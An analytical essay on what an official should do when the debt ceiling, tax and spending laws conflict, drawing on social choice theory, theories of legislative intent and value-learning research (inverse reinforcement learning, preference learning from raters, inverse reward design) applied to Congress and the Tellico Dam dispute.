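Suppose the X date arrives and Congress has done nothing. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, spend and borrow, so a president who breaks any of the three laws takes over a decision that belongs to Congress. Buchanan and Dorf call this a trilemma. Their critics often point out that a president has no power to borrow without Congress's permission. Dorf agrees, but argues in *Is the Debt Ceiling Law the Most Unconstitutional Statute?* (2023) that the question is what to do when every option usurps a power of Congress.

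Buchanan and Dorf offer three principles for choosing which law to break. The president should take as little of Congress's power as possible, do as little practical harm as possible, and leave others able to undo the decision. They conclude that the president should borrow beyond the debt limit.

The best argument for borrowing past the debt limit is that it leaves the president so little to decide. Once Congress has fixed spending and taxes, the amount to borrow is the difference between them. A president who cut spending would have to choose among thousands of programmes. *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Debt Ceiling* (Buchanan and Dorf, 2013) argues that even an equal cut to everything would not be neutral. Officials would have to decide, for instance, whether it applied to contractors' finished work or only to work still to be done.

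More tentatively, they add that if investors would not buy enough of the new bonds, the president should raise taxes unilaterally before cutting any spending. They expected this to surprise readers, and it is surprising because they also describe taxing as the power that seems most important to reserve to Congress.

In 2011 nearly every politician seemed to assume the opposite, that the president would have to limit spending to whatever taxes came in. Michael McConnell, a law professor and former federal judge, has defended this view. He distinguished a president who withholds money because he dislikes a programme, as Richard Nixon did, from one who withholds it because the government has none to spend.

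The strongest case for withholding payments rests on Buchanan and Dorf's own third principle. A late payment is still owed, and Congress can have it paid the next day, but a bond binds the government for years. A later Congress that objected to the bond could escape it only by defaulting on an investor who had bought it in good faith. Buyers would worry about such a default from the start and demand higher interest. Buchanan and Dorf concede the risk to the markets, and *We (Buchanan and Dorf) Aren't the Ones Saying the President Should "Invoke" the Fourteenth Amendment*, a 2021 blog post explaining their position, says that issuing such debt would be "quite terrible".

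They answer that Congress's power to spend is a power to set priorities, and that a president who sets them instead takes that power, whether or not the Treasury has money. This argument is persuasive about cuts but less so about delays. The Treasury's inspector general reported in 2012 that officials preparing for the previous year's crisis had thought the least harmful option was to wait until they had enough money for a whole day's bills and then pay them all. That rule doesn't rank programmes, although the delays would grow every week and people would miss their rent.

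Buchanan and Dorf wrote in 2013 that, to their knowledge, nobody seriously disputed the general rule against unilateral spending cuts by a president. Trump and his budget director, Russell Vought, have since challenged it, arguing that the 1974 law restricting a president's power to withhold money is unconstitutional.

Other lawyers have tried to avoid the choice, some by invoking the Fourteenth Amendment, which says that the validity of the public debt "shall not be questioned". The cap is void if it violates the amendment, and the president can then borrow under the separate statute that authorises borrowing. Buchanan and Dorf find this argument plausible but do not rely on it, because a court might read the amendment as protecting only bondholders.

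The Nation's *More “Dangerous Nonsense” From “The New York Times” on the Debt Ceiling* suggests that the Treasury could raise money in ways the debt limit does not cover, by minting a trillion-dollar platinum coin or selling consols, which pay interest forever and never repay the principal. Buchanan and Dorf think the coin would frighten the markets too much to be practical, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve both ruled it out in 2013.

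Rosenthal (2024) argues that the Constitution provides no way around the cap and that this is good news. He thinks default is unlikely, and says the more realistic threat of a shutdown forces the factions to negotiate or answer to the voters. His argument offers little help to an official on the X date, but it explains why members might want to keep a cap they always end up raising.

### How consistent members pass all three laws

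Members who each favor a sensible budget can still together pass laws that conflict like these, so the conflict doesn't prove that the members are bad at arithmetic.

Suppose a legislature has three members and votes separately on three laws. One orders spending of $100 billion, one keeps taxes at a level that raises $70 billion, and one caps new borrowing at $20 billion. Spending exceeds tax revenue by $30 billion, which is $10 billion more than the cap allows the government to borrow.

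| | Spend $100 billion | Keep taxes at $70 billion | Cap borrowing at $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 |

Member 1 would borrow $30 billion, Member 2 would raise taxes to $80 billion, and Member 3 would cut spending to $90 billion. Each budget adds up within the limits that member accepts, but the legislature has passed a set of laws that nobody can carry out together.

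This is a discursive dilemma, in which majority votes on linked questions produce inconsistent answers even though each voter's own answers are consistent. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had noticed the pattern in courts. One majority of judges may find that a contract existed, a second that the defendant did what the contract forbade, and a third that the defendant owes nothing. The dilemma resembles a majority cycle, except that the members answer yes or no instead of ranking options.

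The example shows that the debt limit conflict could arise this way, but the real votes are harder to interpret. Members sometimes vote against raising the limit as a gesture, because they expect the increase to pass without them. Barack Obama did so as a senator in 2006 and later said he regretted it. In 2011 House Republicans used the limit as leverage and won more than $2 trillion in planned spending cuts. A vote against raising the limit is therefore weak evidence of how much debt a member would accept.

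The 2025 vote also fits the table poorly. The majority passed the tax cuts and the higher debt limit in a single bill, presumably because it expected the borrowing. The present limit may be more a guess about how much debt the next two years would require than a decision that the debt should stop there.

### Why no better count would help

Christian List and Philip Pettit, both philosophers, proved a counterpart of Arrow's theorem for yes-or-no judgments in *Economics and Philosophy* in 2002. They considered a group of two or more people who judge at least two separate claims and the claim that both are true. A voting rule takes everyone's answers and produces answers for the group. List and Pettit asked for a rule that meets these conditions:

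- It works for every combination of members' views, provided that each member has answered every question, answers consistently and accepts whatever follows from those answers. (They called this universal domain.)
- It treats members alike, so that the result does not change if two members swap views (anonymity).
- The group's answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question (systematicity).
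- The group's own answers are complete and consistent, and it accepts whatever follows from them.

No such rule exists, whether it requires a simple majority, a larger one or something more elaborate.

In the budget example, the two claims are that the government should spend $100 billion and that it should keep taxes at $70 billion. A vote for the cap counts as a vote against doing both, since doing both would break the cap. If a voting rule treats members alike, its result can depend only on how many of them accept a claim, not on who they are. If it also treats questions alike, it must give the same answer to any two questions with the same vote counts.

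Two members support the spending, two support the low taxes and two oppose doing both. The rule must therefore accept all three claims or reject all three, and either way the group contradicts itself. If the rule accepts them, the group wants both policies and also opposes having both. If it rejects them, the group opposes each policy and yet wants both together.

The same construction works with more members. In a group of five, suppose two members accept both policies, one accepts only the spending, one accepts only the low taxes, and one accepts neither. Each claim again has three supporters. An even number of members makes the construction simpler, because half can support the spending and half oppose it. The rule must then treat the spending and its rejection alike, so it can't give a definite answer.

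Each law in the example has the same support, so an agent that infers the legislature's goals from its votes alone cannot tell which law the legislature would give up.

### Which law gives way

A legislature can avoid the theorem's conclusion by dropping one of its conditions. It could stop treating every question alike, either by deciding some questions first and deriving the rest or by letting later laws override earlier ones. It could also let one person decide, giving up equal treatment of members. Each method produces a budget that adds up, but each can produce any of the three budgets.

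| Method | Borrow $30 billion | Raise taxes to $80 billion | Cut spending to $90 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide two questions first | Spending and taxes | Spending and the cap | Taxes and the cap |
| Let later laws prevail | The cap is the oldest law | The tax law is the oldest | The spending law is the oldest |
| Delegate | Member 1 decides | Member 2 decides | Member 3 decides |

Buchanan and Dorf in effect favour deciding spending and taxes first and letting those decisions determine borrowing. They argue that the government could not function without spending and tax laws but managed for over a century without a debt ceiling, although they say their conclusion does not depend on this. The history supports their argument less than it seems to, because before the First World War Congress generally authorised particular bond issues and so controlled borrowing more closely than it does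 now.

In 1979 the House first adopted a rule, named after Representative Richard Gephardt, that automatically passed a matching change in the debt limit when the House agreed to the annual budget plan. Members dropped and restored the rule several times. The rule never bound the Senate, which still had to vote on the limit.

Seth Barrett Tillman, another legal scholar, pointed Buchanan and Dorf to wording that might support the reverse order. Appropriations often provide funds "out of any money in the Treasury not otherwise appropriated". On one reading, this means Congress wants the spending only if the Treasury can lawfully raise the cash. The appropriations would then stop when the government hits the debt limit, and the laws would not conflict.

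Buchanan and Dorf reject this reading, for good reasons. Taken literally, the phrase would forbid all deficit spending, even when the debt is well below the cap. The laws behind Social Security do not contain it, so the president would apparently have to respect the cap when paying for essential services but could breach it to pay benefits. The phrase also does not specify which bills to pay. They think it only identifies the account from which the money comes. Congress could adopt Tillman's order by making future appropriations depend on the cap and stating how to make the cuts.

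The rule that later laws prevail is less mechanical than it sounds, because lawyers designed it for conflicts between two statutes, and here any two of the laws are compatible. An official would have to start with the newest law and add older ones until one conflicts with those already included. In the example, this always drops the oldest law.

Among the real statutes in 2027, the annual appropriations will probably be the newest, followed by the cap and the latest tax cuts, which share a date. Since all of these can be obeyed if other laws are not, the whole shortfall would fall on older laws, including those that fix most Social Security benefits. It is hard to believe that anyone in Congress chose that result. Buchanan and Dorf considered the simpler argument that later appropriations had implicitly repealed the cap, and rejected it even though they would have welcomed the outcome. The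 argument would have been difficult anyway, because the Supreme Court is reluctant to find implied repeals in spending bills, as it showed in the Tellico case.

Congress tried a form of delegation in 2011. The Budget Control Act let Obama raise the limit in stages unless Congress passed a resolution blocking the increase, which he could veto. Members could then vote against an increase they knew would happen, as the House did in January 2012. But Congress has never told a president to choose freely among spending, taxes and debt. Buchanan and Dorf argue that it could not constitutionally do so without giving an "intelligible principle" to guide the choice, although courts have rarely struck down a law for lacking one.

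A legislature could also make laws harder to pass. A consistent member can support at most two of the three laws, so 100 senators can cast at most 200 votes in favour. If each law needed 67 votes, all three together would need 201, and the conflict could never arise. The 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate would not prevent it, because three laws would need only 180. But with a higher threshold, the legislature may pass nothing. In the three-member example, no law would pass, and the government would have no budget.

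### Whether there is an agent behind the laws

Congress has not adopted any of these methods as a general rule. But if Congress is an agent with its own point of view, an administrator might be able to work out which law it would give up.

List and Pettit argued in a 2011 book that, despite their theorem, a group can be an agent if it stops deciding each question separately and makes its answers fit together. For example, members can take a provisional vote, compare the result with the group's earlier decisions, and reconsider if the two conflict. Pettit thinks such an agent tries to endorse only views that fit into "a single rational vision" (quoted in Collins and Tan).

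Congress meets this standard, though slowly and badly. It passes incompatible laws, waits until the Treasury warns that it is running out of money, and then changes the cap. An administrator who followed Pettit should report the conflict early and give Congress time to correct it, as the Treasury does with its extraordinary measures. This is good advice until the X date. If Congress still hasn't corrected itself by then, the theory implies that it has failed to form a single view, so there is none for the administrator to discover.

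Richard Ekins, a legal scholar, views legislatures more favorably. According to Collins and Tan's summary of his 2012 book, legislators share a standing intention to make law for the common good. Each bill is an "open proposal" that every member can examine, and it means what a reasonable sole legislator would probably have intended by it. This describes well how a chamber can adopt a complicated bill as a single plan, even if members would have disagreed about its parts.

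It is less useful when the conflict lies between bills. Collins and Tan object that Ekins considers the intention behind each law in isolation. An administrator who did this would find a sensible reason for each law, whether it set the spending, the taxes or the cap, but still could not obey all three. Congress could avoid the problem by voting on whole budgets, but in the three-member example, each member would propose a different budget and none would have a majority. If the members voted on the budgets in pairs, the winner might depend on the order of the votes, as it did with Riker's school bills.

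Doerfler denies that Congress has a real collective view because its members have not agreed to let anyone speak for them. He adds that they have no way to reconcile what a committee meant by a bill with what the members who wrote later amendments meant.

Doerfler still thinks readers cannot do without legislative intent. The War Powers Resolution, for example, requires a president to stop using the armed forces after 60 days unless Congress "has declared war". Everyone takes this to mean a declaration about the present conflict, not the 1941 declaration against Japan, because they understand what Congress was trying to do. Doerfler therefore treats legislative intent as a useful fiction, like a children's game in which a twig counts as a gun. The gun is made up, but whether Mary has one in the game depends on whether she is really holding a twig.

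The fiction of a single author works well for the War Powers Resolution because one person could easily have meant what everyone takes it to mean. For the debt limit, the administrator has to imagine one author who ordered $100 billion of spending and $70 billion of taxes but allowed only $20 billion of borrowing. The administrator would naturally ask such a person what they wanted, but if they did not answer, the fiction would give no basis for choosing which order to disobey. Doerfler's approach does not hide this problem, but the administrator still needs a separate rule, such as Buchanan and Dorf's principles, for acting without an instruction.

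Collins and Tan come closest to an answer. They hold that the legislature is committed to the spending laws, the tax code and the cap, and to whatever else its procedures admit, such as committee reports and generally known facts. They compare it to a commander who gives an order and later gives the opposite one. A subordinate should first look for a way to obey both. If there isn't one, the subordinate should assume that the commander has withdrawn the earlier order.

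Neither step helps an administrator much with the debt limit. Tillman's reading is the most promising way to reconcile the laws, but it fails. The rule about later laws puts the burden on pensioners. However, Collins and Tan also say that statements of purpose are more fundamental than other commitments, because they explain more of what the agent does. And when the content of an intention doesn't settle what to do, those who apply it may use their own beliefs about which means will achieve its ends.

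An administrator could build a respectable case for borrowing on this basis. Thousands of programmes depend on the spending laws, and missed payments would damage most of them. The cap is presumably meant to restrain debt, but the GAO's evidence suggests that even approaching a default makes borrowing more expensive. Breaching the cap might therefore serve its purpose better than obeying it. Buchanan and Dorf also conclude in favour of borrowing, but they ask which powers belong to Congress rather than what Congress wants.

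The argument's weakness is that it can easily undo a compromise. Collins and Tan discuss the 1964 Civil Rights Act, in which moderate senators insisted on letting employers use ability tests. They would read that provision in light of the Act's broader purpose even if the moderates, whose votes the bill needed, had understood it differently. The debt limit may be a similar concession. Some members may tolerate a large spending bill because they expect to bargain again when the debt reaches the cap. An administrator who borrowed past the cap, citing Congress's overall purposes, would take away that bargaining power without a vote in Congress.

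## Inferring a goal from inconsistent acts

An administrator facing the debt limit can at least read what each law requires. A value-learning system using inverse reinforcement learning would instead treat Congress's laws and votes as behaviour, like the commuter's trips by bicycle and bus, and infer from them what Congress wants. The Tellico record is a good test because Congress acted on both sides of the question.

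### Counting the acts at Tellico

Suppose a program considers only two hypotheses. Under "species first", Congress gets a reward of 1 for an act that favours the snail darter and 0 for one that favours the dam. "Dam first" swaps these rewards. In the noisy-choice model, Congress takes the act it prefers with probability exp(β) / (exp(β) + 1), and the other with probability 1 / (exp(β) + 1). An act that favours the snail darter is therefore exp(β) times as likely under "species first" as under "dam first", so the program multiplies its odds on "species first" by exp(β). After an act that favours the dam, it multiplies them by exp(−β).

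The table starts from even odds and sets β at 1, so that each act changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

| What counts as an act | For the fish | For the dam | Odds, species first to dam first | Chance of "species first" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every annual appropriation, 1967–1977 | 0 | 11 | 1 to 60,000 | 0.002% |
| Appropriations after TVA told Congress of the fish | 0 | 3 | 1 to 20 | 5% |
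| The two Senate votes of 1979 | 1 | 1 | Even | 50% |
| The last enacted law | 0 | 1 | 1 to 2.7 | 27% |
| Each senator's vote in those two Senate votes | 97 | 93 | 55 to 1 | 98% |

Most of the eleven appropriations should not count as evidence. Nobody knew the fish existed until 1973, so before then even a Congress devoted to endangered species would have paid for the dam. TVA first described the problem to the appropriations committees in April 1975, which leaves only the appropriations that the president signed in December 1975, July 1976 and August 1977.

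Burger narrowed the list further in *Hill* (opinion on Justia). He set aside the money Congress voted before the government listed the fish as endangered, although the president signed the 1975 bill after the listing. He also discounted the 1976 money, because the trial judge had just ruled for TVA, which gave members of Congress little reason to worry. That left the 1977 appropriation, which he also gave little weight.

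The program could also count the Endangered Species Act, which would change the odds from 1:20 to about 1:7. But the formula would then give a major statute the same weight as a lump-sum appropriation for TVA that didn't mention the dam.

The Senate voted 53 to 45 for the fish in July 1979 and 48 to 44 for the dam in September, according to Voteview. If the program counts each result as one act, the two cancel out whatever the value of β and leave its odds unchanged. If it counts every senator's vote separately, the result is near certainty that the Senate put species first, because the fish received more votes in total. In early August the House had refused to drop the exemption, by 258 to 156 according to the League of Conservation Voters. Adding those votes shifts the odds to a 43-digit number to one in favour of the dam. Such certainty is absurd, because the formula treats each vote as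 an independent choice when members follow their parties, their leaders and one another.

The last enacted law is the spending bill with the Tellico rider, which the U.S. Congress passed as *Public Law 96-69* (1979). Odds of 2.7 to 1 seem too low for the only act in the table that expressly ranked the dam above the fish. A programmer could set β at 3 for express overrides, which would raise the odds to 20 to 1, and at 0 for appropriations that don't mention the conflict, which would leave the odds unchanged. The presumption against implied repeal treats such appropriations in roughly the same way. But the program could not have inferred these settings from the acts, since it needs the settings before it can infer anything from the acts.

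Neither hypothesis fits the record very well. Congress exempted one dam and kept the general prohibition, so "species first, except at Tellico" fits better. The program can't infer that goal unless someone adds it to its list of hypotheses.

### Why behaviour fits every goal

The difficulty of choosing β is one case of a general result that Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They treat behaviour as produced by two unknowns, the reward function and the planner. The planner is whatever turns a reward into actions, including all the agent's biases and mistakes. The noisy-choice formula with a particular β is one such planner.

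Even if an observer knew what a person would do in every possible situation, any reward function would be compatible with that behaviour, because some planner would turn that reward into those actions. Similarly, an observer could know how Congress would vote on every possible bill and still not know what it wanted.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three extreme explanations, which they call degenerate. Applied to Tellico, they look like this:

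- The agent is fully rational. Its reward is 1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else, and it always picks the highest reward. Congress wanted to protect the fish in 1973 and to fund the dam in 1976, and in 1979 the Senate wanted the exemption gone in July and back in September.
- The agent is fully anti-rational. Its reward is the exact opposite, and it always picks the lowest. Congress disliked every one of these acts and chose them for that reason.
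- The agent is indifferent. Its reward is zero for everything, and the planner simply produces the behaviour. Congress wanted nothing, and its procedures turned out laws.

Nobody believes that Congress is anti-rational, but the other two explanations resemble respectable legal views. Radin's scepticism about legislative intent is close to the explanation that Congress is indifferent. The view that Congress always wants exactly what it has just enacted is close to the explanation that it is fully rational. This last view can never be wrong about the past, but it doesn't help an official with a question on which Congress has not acted.

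A scientist would normally deal with this by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the explanation in full. Running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour, so no explanation that fits can be much shorter than a bare description of the behaviour. The degenerate explanations are barely longer than that description. The indifferent one, for instance, is the description plus an instruction to ignore the reward. All three are therefore among the shortest explanations available.

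A sensible explanation of a person's behavior is probably longer, because it has to specify which acts were mistakes and how large each mistake was. People disagree about this across cultures, and individuals change their minds about it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim about length but do not prove it, and they admit that "sensible" is hard to define. Their measure of length also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right explanation is one character long, although no ordinary language is like that.

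A second result does not depend on those doubts. Reversing both the reward and the planner in the most sensible explanation anyone can find leaves the behaviour the same, because the two reversals cancel out, and makes the explanation only a few characters longer. Simplicity is therefore no basis for distinguishing what an agent wants from the exact opposite. A wrong guess may also lead to a large loss. Whatever a machine does without knowing the true reward, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible.

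The same act can serve opposite goals, so it might help to look at how the agent reached its decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been betting as though he holds that pair. Alice calls his bet. If she worked out her chances from the cards, she expected to win and wants the money. If she judged them from Bob's confidence, she expected to lose and may be trying to flatter him.

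Lawyers read legislative history to find the calculation behind Congress's decisions, and the Democrats' private count before the 1956 school vote revealed part of one party's calculation. But Armstrong and Mindermann warn that seeing an agent's internal calculation helps only if the observer knows what its parts mean. A variable called "chance of winning" might represent something else. Committee reports can mislead in the same way, as those that drew on TVA's testimony did.

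### Canons as the missing assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake. Nobody can derive these assumptions from observation alone, a point the two connect to David Hume's argument that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be. People can infer one another's goals because they already share many such assumptions.

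Lawyers have had a written set of assumptions about how legislatures act for centuries, in the canons of construction. Hart and Sacks's presumption of reasonable legislators is a similar assumption, and it rules out an anti-rational Congress, one that systematically acts against its own goals. The presumption that every word in a statute has some effect makes it harder to treat the wording as an accident. The presumption against implied repeal describes a particular kind of mistake, in which members fund a project without noticing that another law forbids it.

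Canons are useful here because they are public and most of them predate the dispute, so an AI could not easily invent one to suit the answer it preferred. A legislature could also pass a law against a canon it disliked.

But a canon that describes the planner wrongly will produce the wrong goal. Drafters often repeat themselves on purpose, so a program that gave each repeated word its own meaning would find aims that nobody had. Canons also conflict, as the ones Burger and Powell relied on in *Hill* did, and choosing between them requires an assumption that the canons do not provide. Some canons were never meant to describe Congress at all. A program that treated Gorsuch's narrow reading of agents' powers as evidence about Congress would mistakenly attribute the judge's caution to Congress.

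So an AI whose job is to find out what the law requires can take its assumptions from canons. What the law requires depends partly on which assumptions courts have adopted, and an AI can look those up. Canons are much less useful to an AI that must forecast the next vote or propose a bill that Congress would like. For example, no canon explains why the Senate changed its mind about Tellico between July and September.

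Better surveys of drafters could correct a false description of how Congress works but, as Manning argued, could not settle what counts as Congress's decision. Armstrong and Mindermann used mathematics to reach much the same conclusion about people, without mentioning legislatures.

### One score for many voters

So far we have treated Congress as a single agent with a single planner. People who train chatbots have to deal directly with more than one mind. They ask many raters which of two answers is better, then use the noisy-choice formula to fit one score to each answer, as if one rather erratic person had made every comparison.

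Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what those scores mean when raters differ in ways the program's data doesn't record. They call these differences hidden context, which can be the rater's identity or the instructions, if some raters were judging helpfulness and others safety. They proved that the scores rank the options by Borda count, the share of comparisons an option wins, averaged over its rivals. This amounts to the points system from the school example. The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair of options is equally likely to be compared.

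Consider Riker's three groups again, and suppose they are equal in size. Two-thirds of the House prefers the amended bill to the plain one, two-thirds prefers the plain bill to no bill, and two-thirds prefers no bill to the amended one. Each option therefore wins two-thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one-third with the other:

(2/3 + 1/3) / 2 = 1/2

All three have the same Borda count, so the program gives them the same score. It then predicts that every vote will be a coin toss, although the House would decide each one by two to one. A House whose members did not care about schools would produce identical scores, so the learned reward alone does not show that there is a conflict.

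When the groups are unequal, the program does pick a winner. Suppose Republicans make up 35 per cent of the House, northern Democrats 40 per cent and southern Democrats 25 per cent. The amended bill wins 75 per cent of its comparisons with the plain bill and 40 per cent of those with no bill, an average of 57.5 per cent. No bill averages 47.5 per cent and the plain bill 45 per cent. The program therefore picks the amended bill, and the scores don't show that 60 per cent of members would rather have no bill.

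A real legislature also breaks the assumption about pairs, because whoever controls the agenda decides which comparisons take place. In 1956 the House never voted on the plain bill against no bill. Suppose a program fits the formula to the two votes the House did hold. The 225 to 192 vote puts the amended bill ahead of the plain one by 1.17 to 1, and the 224 to 194 vote puts having no bill ahead of the amended one by 1.15 to 1. The program multiplies these ratios and predicts that the plain bill would lose to having no bill by 1.35 to 1, with about 57 per cent voting against it. But the private count of Democrats suggested that the plain bill would have passed easily. The program's ranking fits both recorded votes perfectly, so checking it against them would not reveal the error.

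Votes also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are federal aid for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to leave them out. Suppose 80 per cent of users lose one point of benefit from seeing the information and 20 per cent gain ten. Including it adds 1.2 points of benefit on average, but four users in five prefer the answer without it. They proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has. In Congress, bargaining shows something of how much members care, since they give up things they care about less to get things they care about more, but the final tally doesn't record those trades.

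Raters who understand the method also have a reason to lie, as voters do under a Borda count. A rater can lower the score of their favorite's rival by ranking it last, even if they think it second best. Legislators have long experience with strategic voting, and the change in voting on desegregation between 1956 and 1957 suggests that they can learn it within a year.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to learn a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single score. They tested it on a public dataset in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, without labelling which was which for the program. In one version of the method, the options explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores when the program was trained on the helpfulness data alone, 77 per cent when it was trained on the harmlessness data alone, and 53 per cent when it was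 trained on both. The program had therefore detected a disagreement that nobody had labelled.

They then scored each answer by the low end of its range, which penalises answers that some raters would hate. Ordinary scoring ranked the harmful answer higher for 25 per cent of a set of prompts designed to trick chatbots. The more successful version of the new method cut this to 13 per cent and was only slightly worse at judging helpfulness.

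For a legislature, the warning would be more useful than the caution. An AI that learned that members disagreed sharply about a school bill could report this to them and ask about it. If it instead avoided whatever some members hated, it would usually favour doing nothing, which in 1956 was what the bill's opponents wanted. The warning also has limits, because one version of the method describes each option by an average and a bell-shaped spread. In that version the option with the higher average always wins most comparisons, so the predictions can never form a circle, even if the votes do.

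Another approach models each member separately. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent its own weights on a shared list of values, and test the method on simulations of firefighters and of drivers choosing routes. A program could describe the House this way, with Republicans putting little weight on federal aid and southern Democrats putting a great deal on segregation. This would describe the House much better than one score per bill. But someone would still have to combine the members' weights into a decision, and Arrow's theorem applies to that step.

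### Principals who err, or are still learning

Researchers have made more progress with a single, imperfect principal. In 2015 Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman built models of agents with particular biases, such as planning only a short way ahead or giving too much weight to immediate pleasures. Their programs inferred an agent's bias and preferences together. As Armstrong and Mindermann explain, this work showed why the noisy-choice model can fail. That model treats mistakes as random, so a program that uses it will interpret a repeated mistake as a preference.

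Suppose a man sets out each day for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. The noisy-choice model infers that he likes doughnuts best, while a model that allows for temptation can infer that he would rather have reached the café. Congress behaves in a way that looks rather similar when it keeps the debt limit but raises it whenever the debt reaches it. A program with a model of temptation might infer that Congress truly wants to borrow less, while another might infer that it wants to borrow and keeps the limit for show or for bargaining. The record fits both inferences, and it is unclear who in Congress would be feeling the temptation.

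People may also choose badly because they have not yet found out what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues at Berkeley studied this case in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026). In their model, a learner acts repeatedly and sees the reward after each act. A predictor sees only the acts and tries to work out the reward function. In one of their examples, a new customer of a film service tries several genres before discovering a taste for thrillers.

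The proofs give different results for two kinds of learner. A "no-regret" learner is one whose average shortfall, compared with always taking the best single act, shrinks to zero over time. The predictor can do well with this learner by simply assuming that its latest act is the best one. In the simplest setting, with rewards between 0 and 1, the predictor's total shortfall is at most one point more than the learner's. If the learner's shortfall is 100 points over 10,000 choices, the predictor's is at most 101.

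But the predictor cannot recover the rest of the preferences. Suppose the learner chooses the same act every time. That act may be the only good option, or all the options may be equally good. Both explanations fit the behavior, so any method must be badly wrong in at least one of these cases, and its total error grows in proportion to the number of choices.

The other kind of learner follows the noisy-choice formula, using its own estimates of the rewards, which gradually become accurate. Its occasional second-best choices are informative. If it chooses one option 70 per cent of the time, another 20 and a third 10, and β is 1, then the first is worth about 1.25 points more than the second and the second about 0.7 more than the third. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that the average error of a predictor who counts choices in this way shrinks towards zero, provided the learner improves fast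 enough. The predictor must know β, and the learner must have tried every option at least once. The guarantee is weaker for options that the learner rarely picks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also conjectured some further guarantees about how closely the predictor could match the learner's pattern of choices.

A legislature meets almost none of these conditions. Congress doesn't see the reward after each act. It paid for Tellico for years before the reservoir filled, based on outdated estimates. It also doesn't try every option, since it can't flood a valley one year and restore it the next to compare results. Most of its choices come up only once, in a form someone else drafted.

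The theory also assumes one true reward that stays the same while the learner improves. Congress may change its behaviour because it has learned something or because elections have replaced its members. The Senate's reversal on Tellico in 1979 probably reflected neither learning nor a change of members.

The predictor's simple rule matches an old legal rule that the latest law prevails, but for a different reason. In the Berkeley model, the latest act deserves trust because the learner has had the most practice by then. Courts follow the latest law because the current legislature has the authority to change earlier laws, even if it understands the problem less well. In October 1979, a TVA official had to finish the dam solely because Congress had that authority, and it would have been rash to infer that Congress had learned how much it valued dams.

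## Treating a statute as a flawed statement of its goal

Congress writes statutes to tell people what to do. A value-learning program could therefore treat the Endangered Species Act as an instruction instead of as one more thing Congress did, like its appropriations. But people who write instructions leave things out. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to learn from a written goal without trusting it completely.

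### What the designer had in mind

In their example, an engineer called Alice is building a robot to cross open ground. She wants it to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function for those. When the robot later meets lava, the function gives the lava an arbitrary score, and a robot that just maximises its score may drive into it.

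Alice's function is a proxy reward, a written or coded goal that imperfectly represents what its author wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the proxy as evidence about her real goal, assuming that she probably chose one that would produce good behaviour in the places she was thinking of. None of those places contained lava, so the proxy would have worked equally well there whether she hated lava or didn't care about it. The robot should therefore treat both as possible.

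In symbols, the chance that a designer writes a particular proxy is

P(proxy | w, M) ∝ exp(β × E[w · φ(ξ)])

The true goal is w, a list of weights such as minus 2 for each step on grass. M is the environment the designer had in mind. ξ is a route the robot might take through M while pursuing the proxy, and φ(ξ) counts what happens on that route, such as steps on grass. Multiplying each count by its weight and adding the results gives w · φ(ξ), the route's true value, and E averages this over the routes the robot might take. As before, β measures how reliably the designer chooses well. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".

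The program then reasons backwards from the proxy to the goal:

P(w | proxy, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × E[w · φ(ξ)]) / Z(w)

P(w) is how likely the goal seemed before anyone saw the proxy. Z(w) adds up the exponential term for every proxy the designer could have written. Dividing by Z(w) stops the program from rating a goal as more likely merely because any proxy would have served it well.

Nobody in Congress discussed nearly finished dams in 1973, so the Tellico Dam was an unforeseen case, rather like the lava. Suppose Congress was choosing between a flat ban on jeopardising species and a duty to protect them only where practicable. The table scores each wording by how well it would have served three possible goals in the cases members did discuss, such as bombing practice near whooping cranes. The scores are invented, β is 1, and the goals start out equally likely.

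| Possible goal | Score of flat ban | Score of "practicable" | Chance of writing the flat ban | Chance of this goal, given the flat ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save species at any cost | 2 | 0 | 88% | 47% |
| Save species unless a project is nearly finished | 2 | 0 | 88% | 47% |
| Save species only when it is cheap | 0 | 2 | 12% | 6% |

The flat ban is strong evidence against the third goal, because Congress could have dropped the ban and kept the weaker wording. But the ban doesn't distinguish between the first two goals, which differ only in cases that nobody had in mind.

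Burger pointed out that the Act contained no exception for projects already under way. On this model, that matters only if members were thinking about such projects. If they were not, an exception would have served the first two goals as well as the flat ban did, so we can't infer from its absence which goal they had. If they were, someone with the second goal would have preferred to write the exception. Suppose that in that case the flat ban scores 2 and the exception 1 under the first goal, and the scores are reversed under the second. The flat ban is then 2.7 times as likely under the first goal as under the second.

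So Burger and Powell were partly disagreeing about M. Powell remarked that Congress would have debated furiously had it understood the Act to threaten existing dams, which is good evidence that M did not include them. Legislative history, such as hearings and debates, can therefore show which situations members were considering even when it can't show what they collectively wanted.

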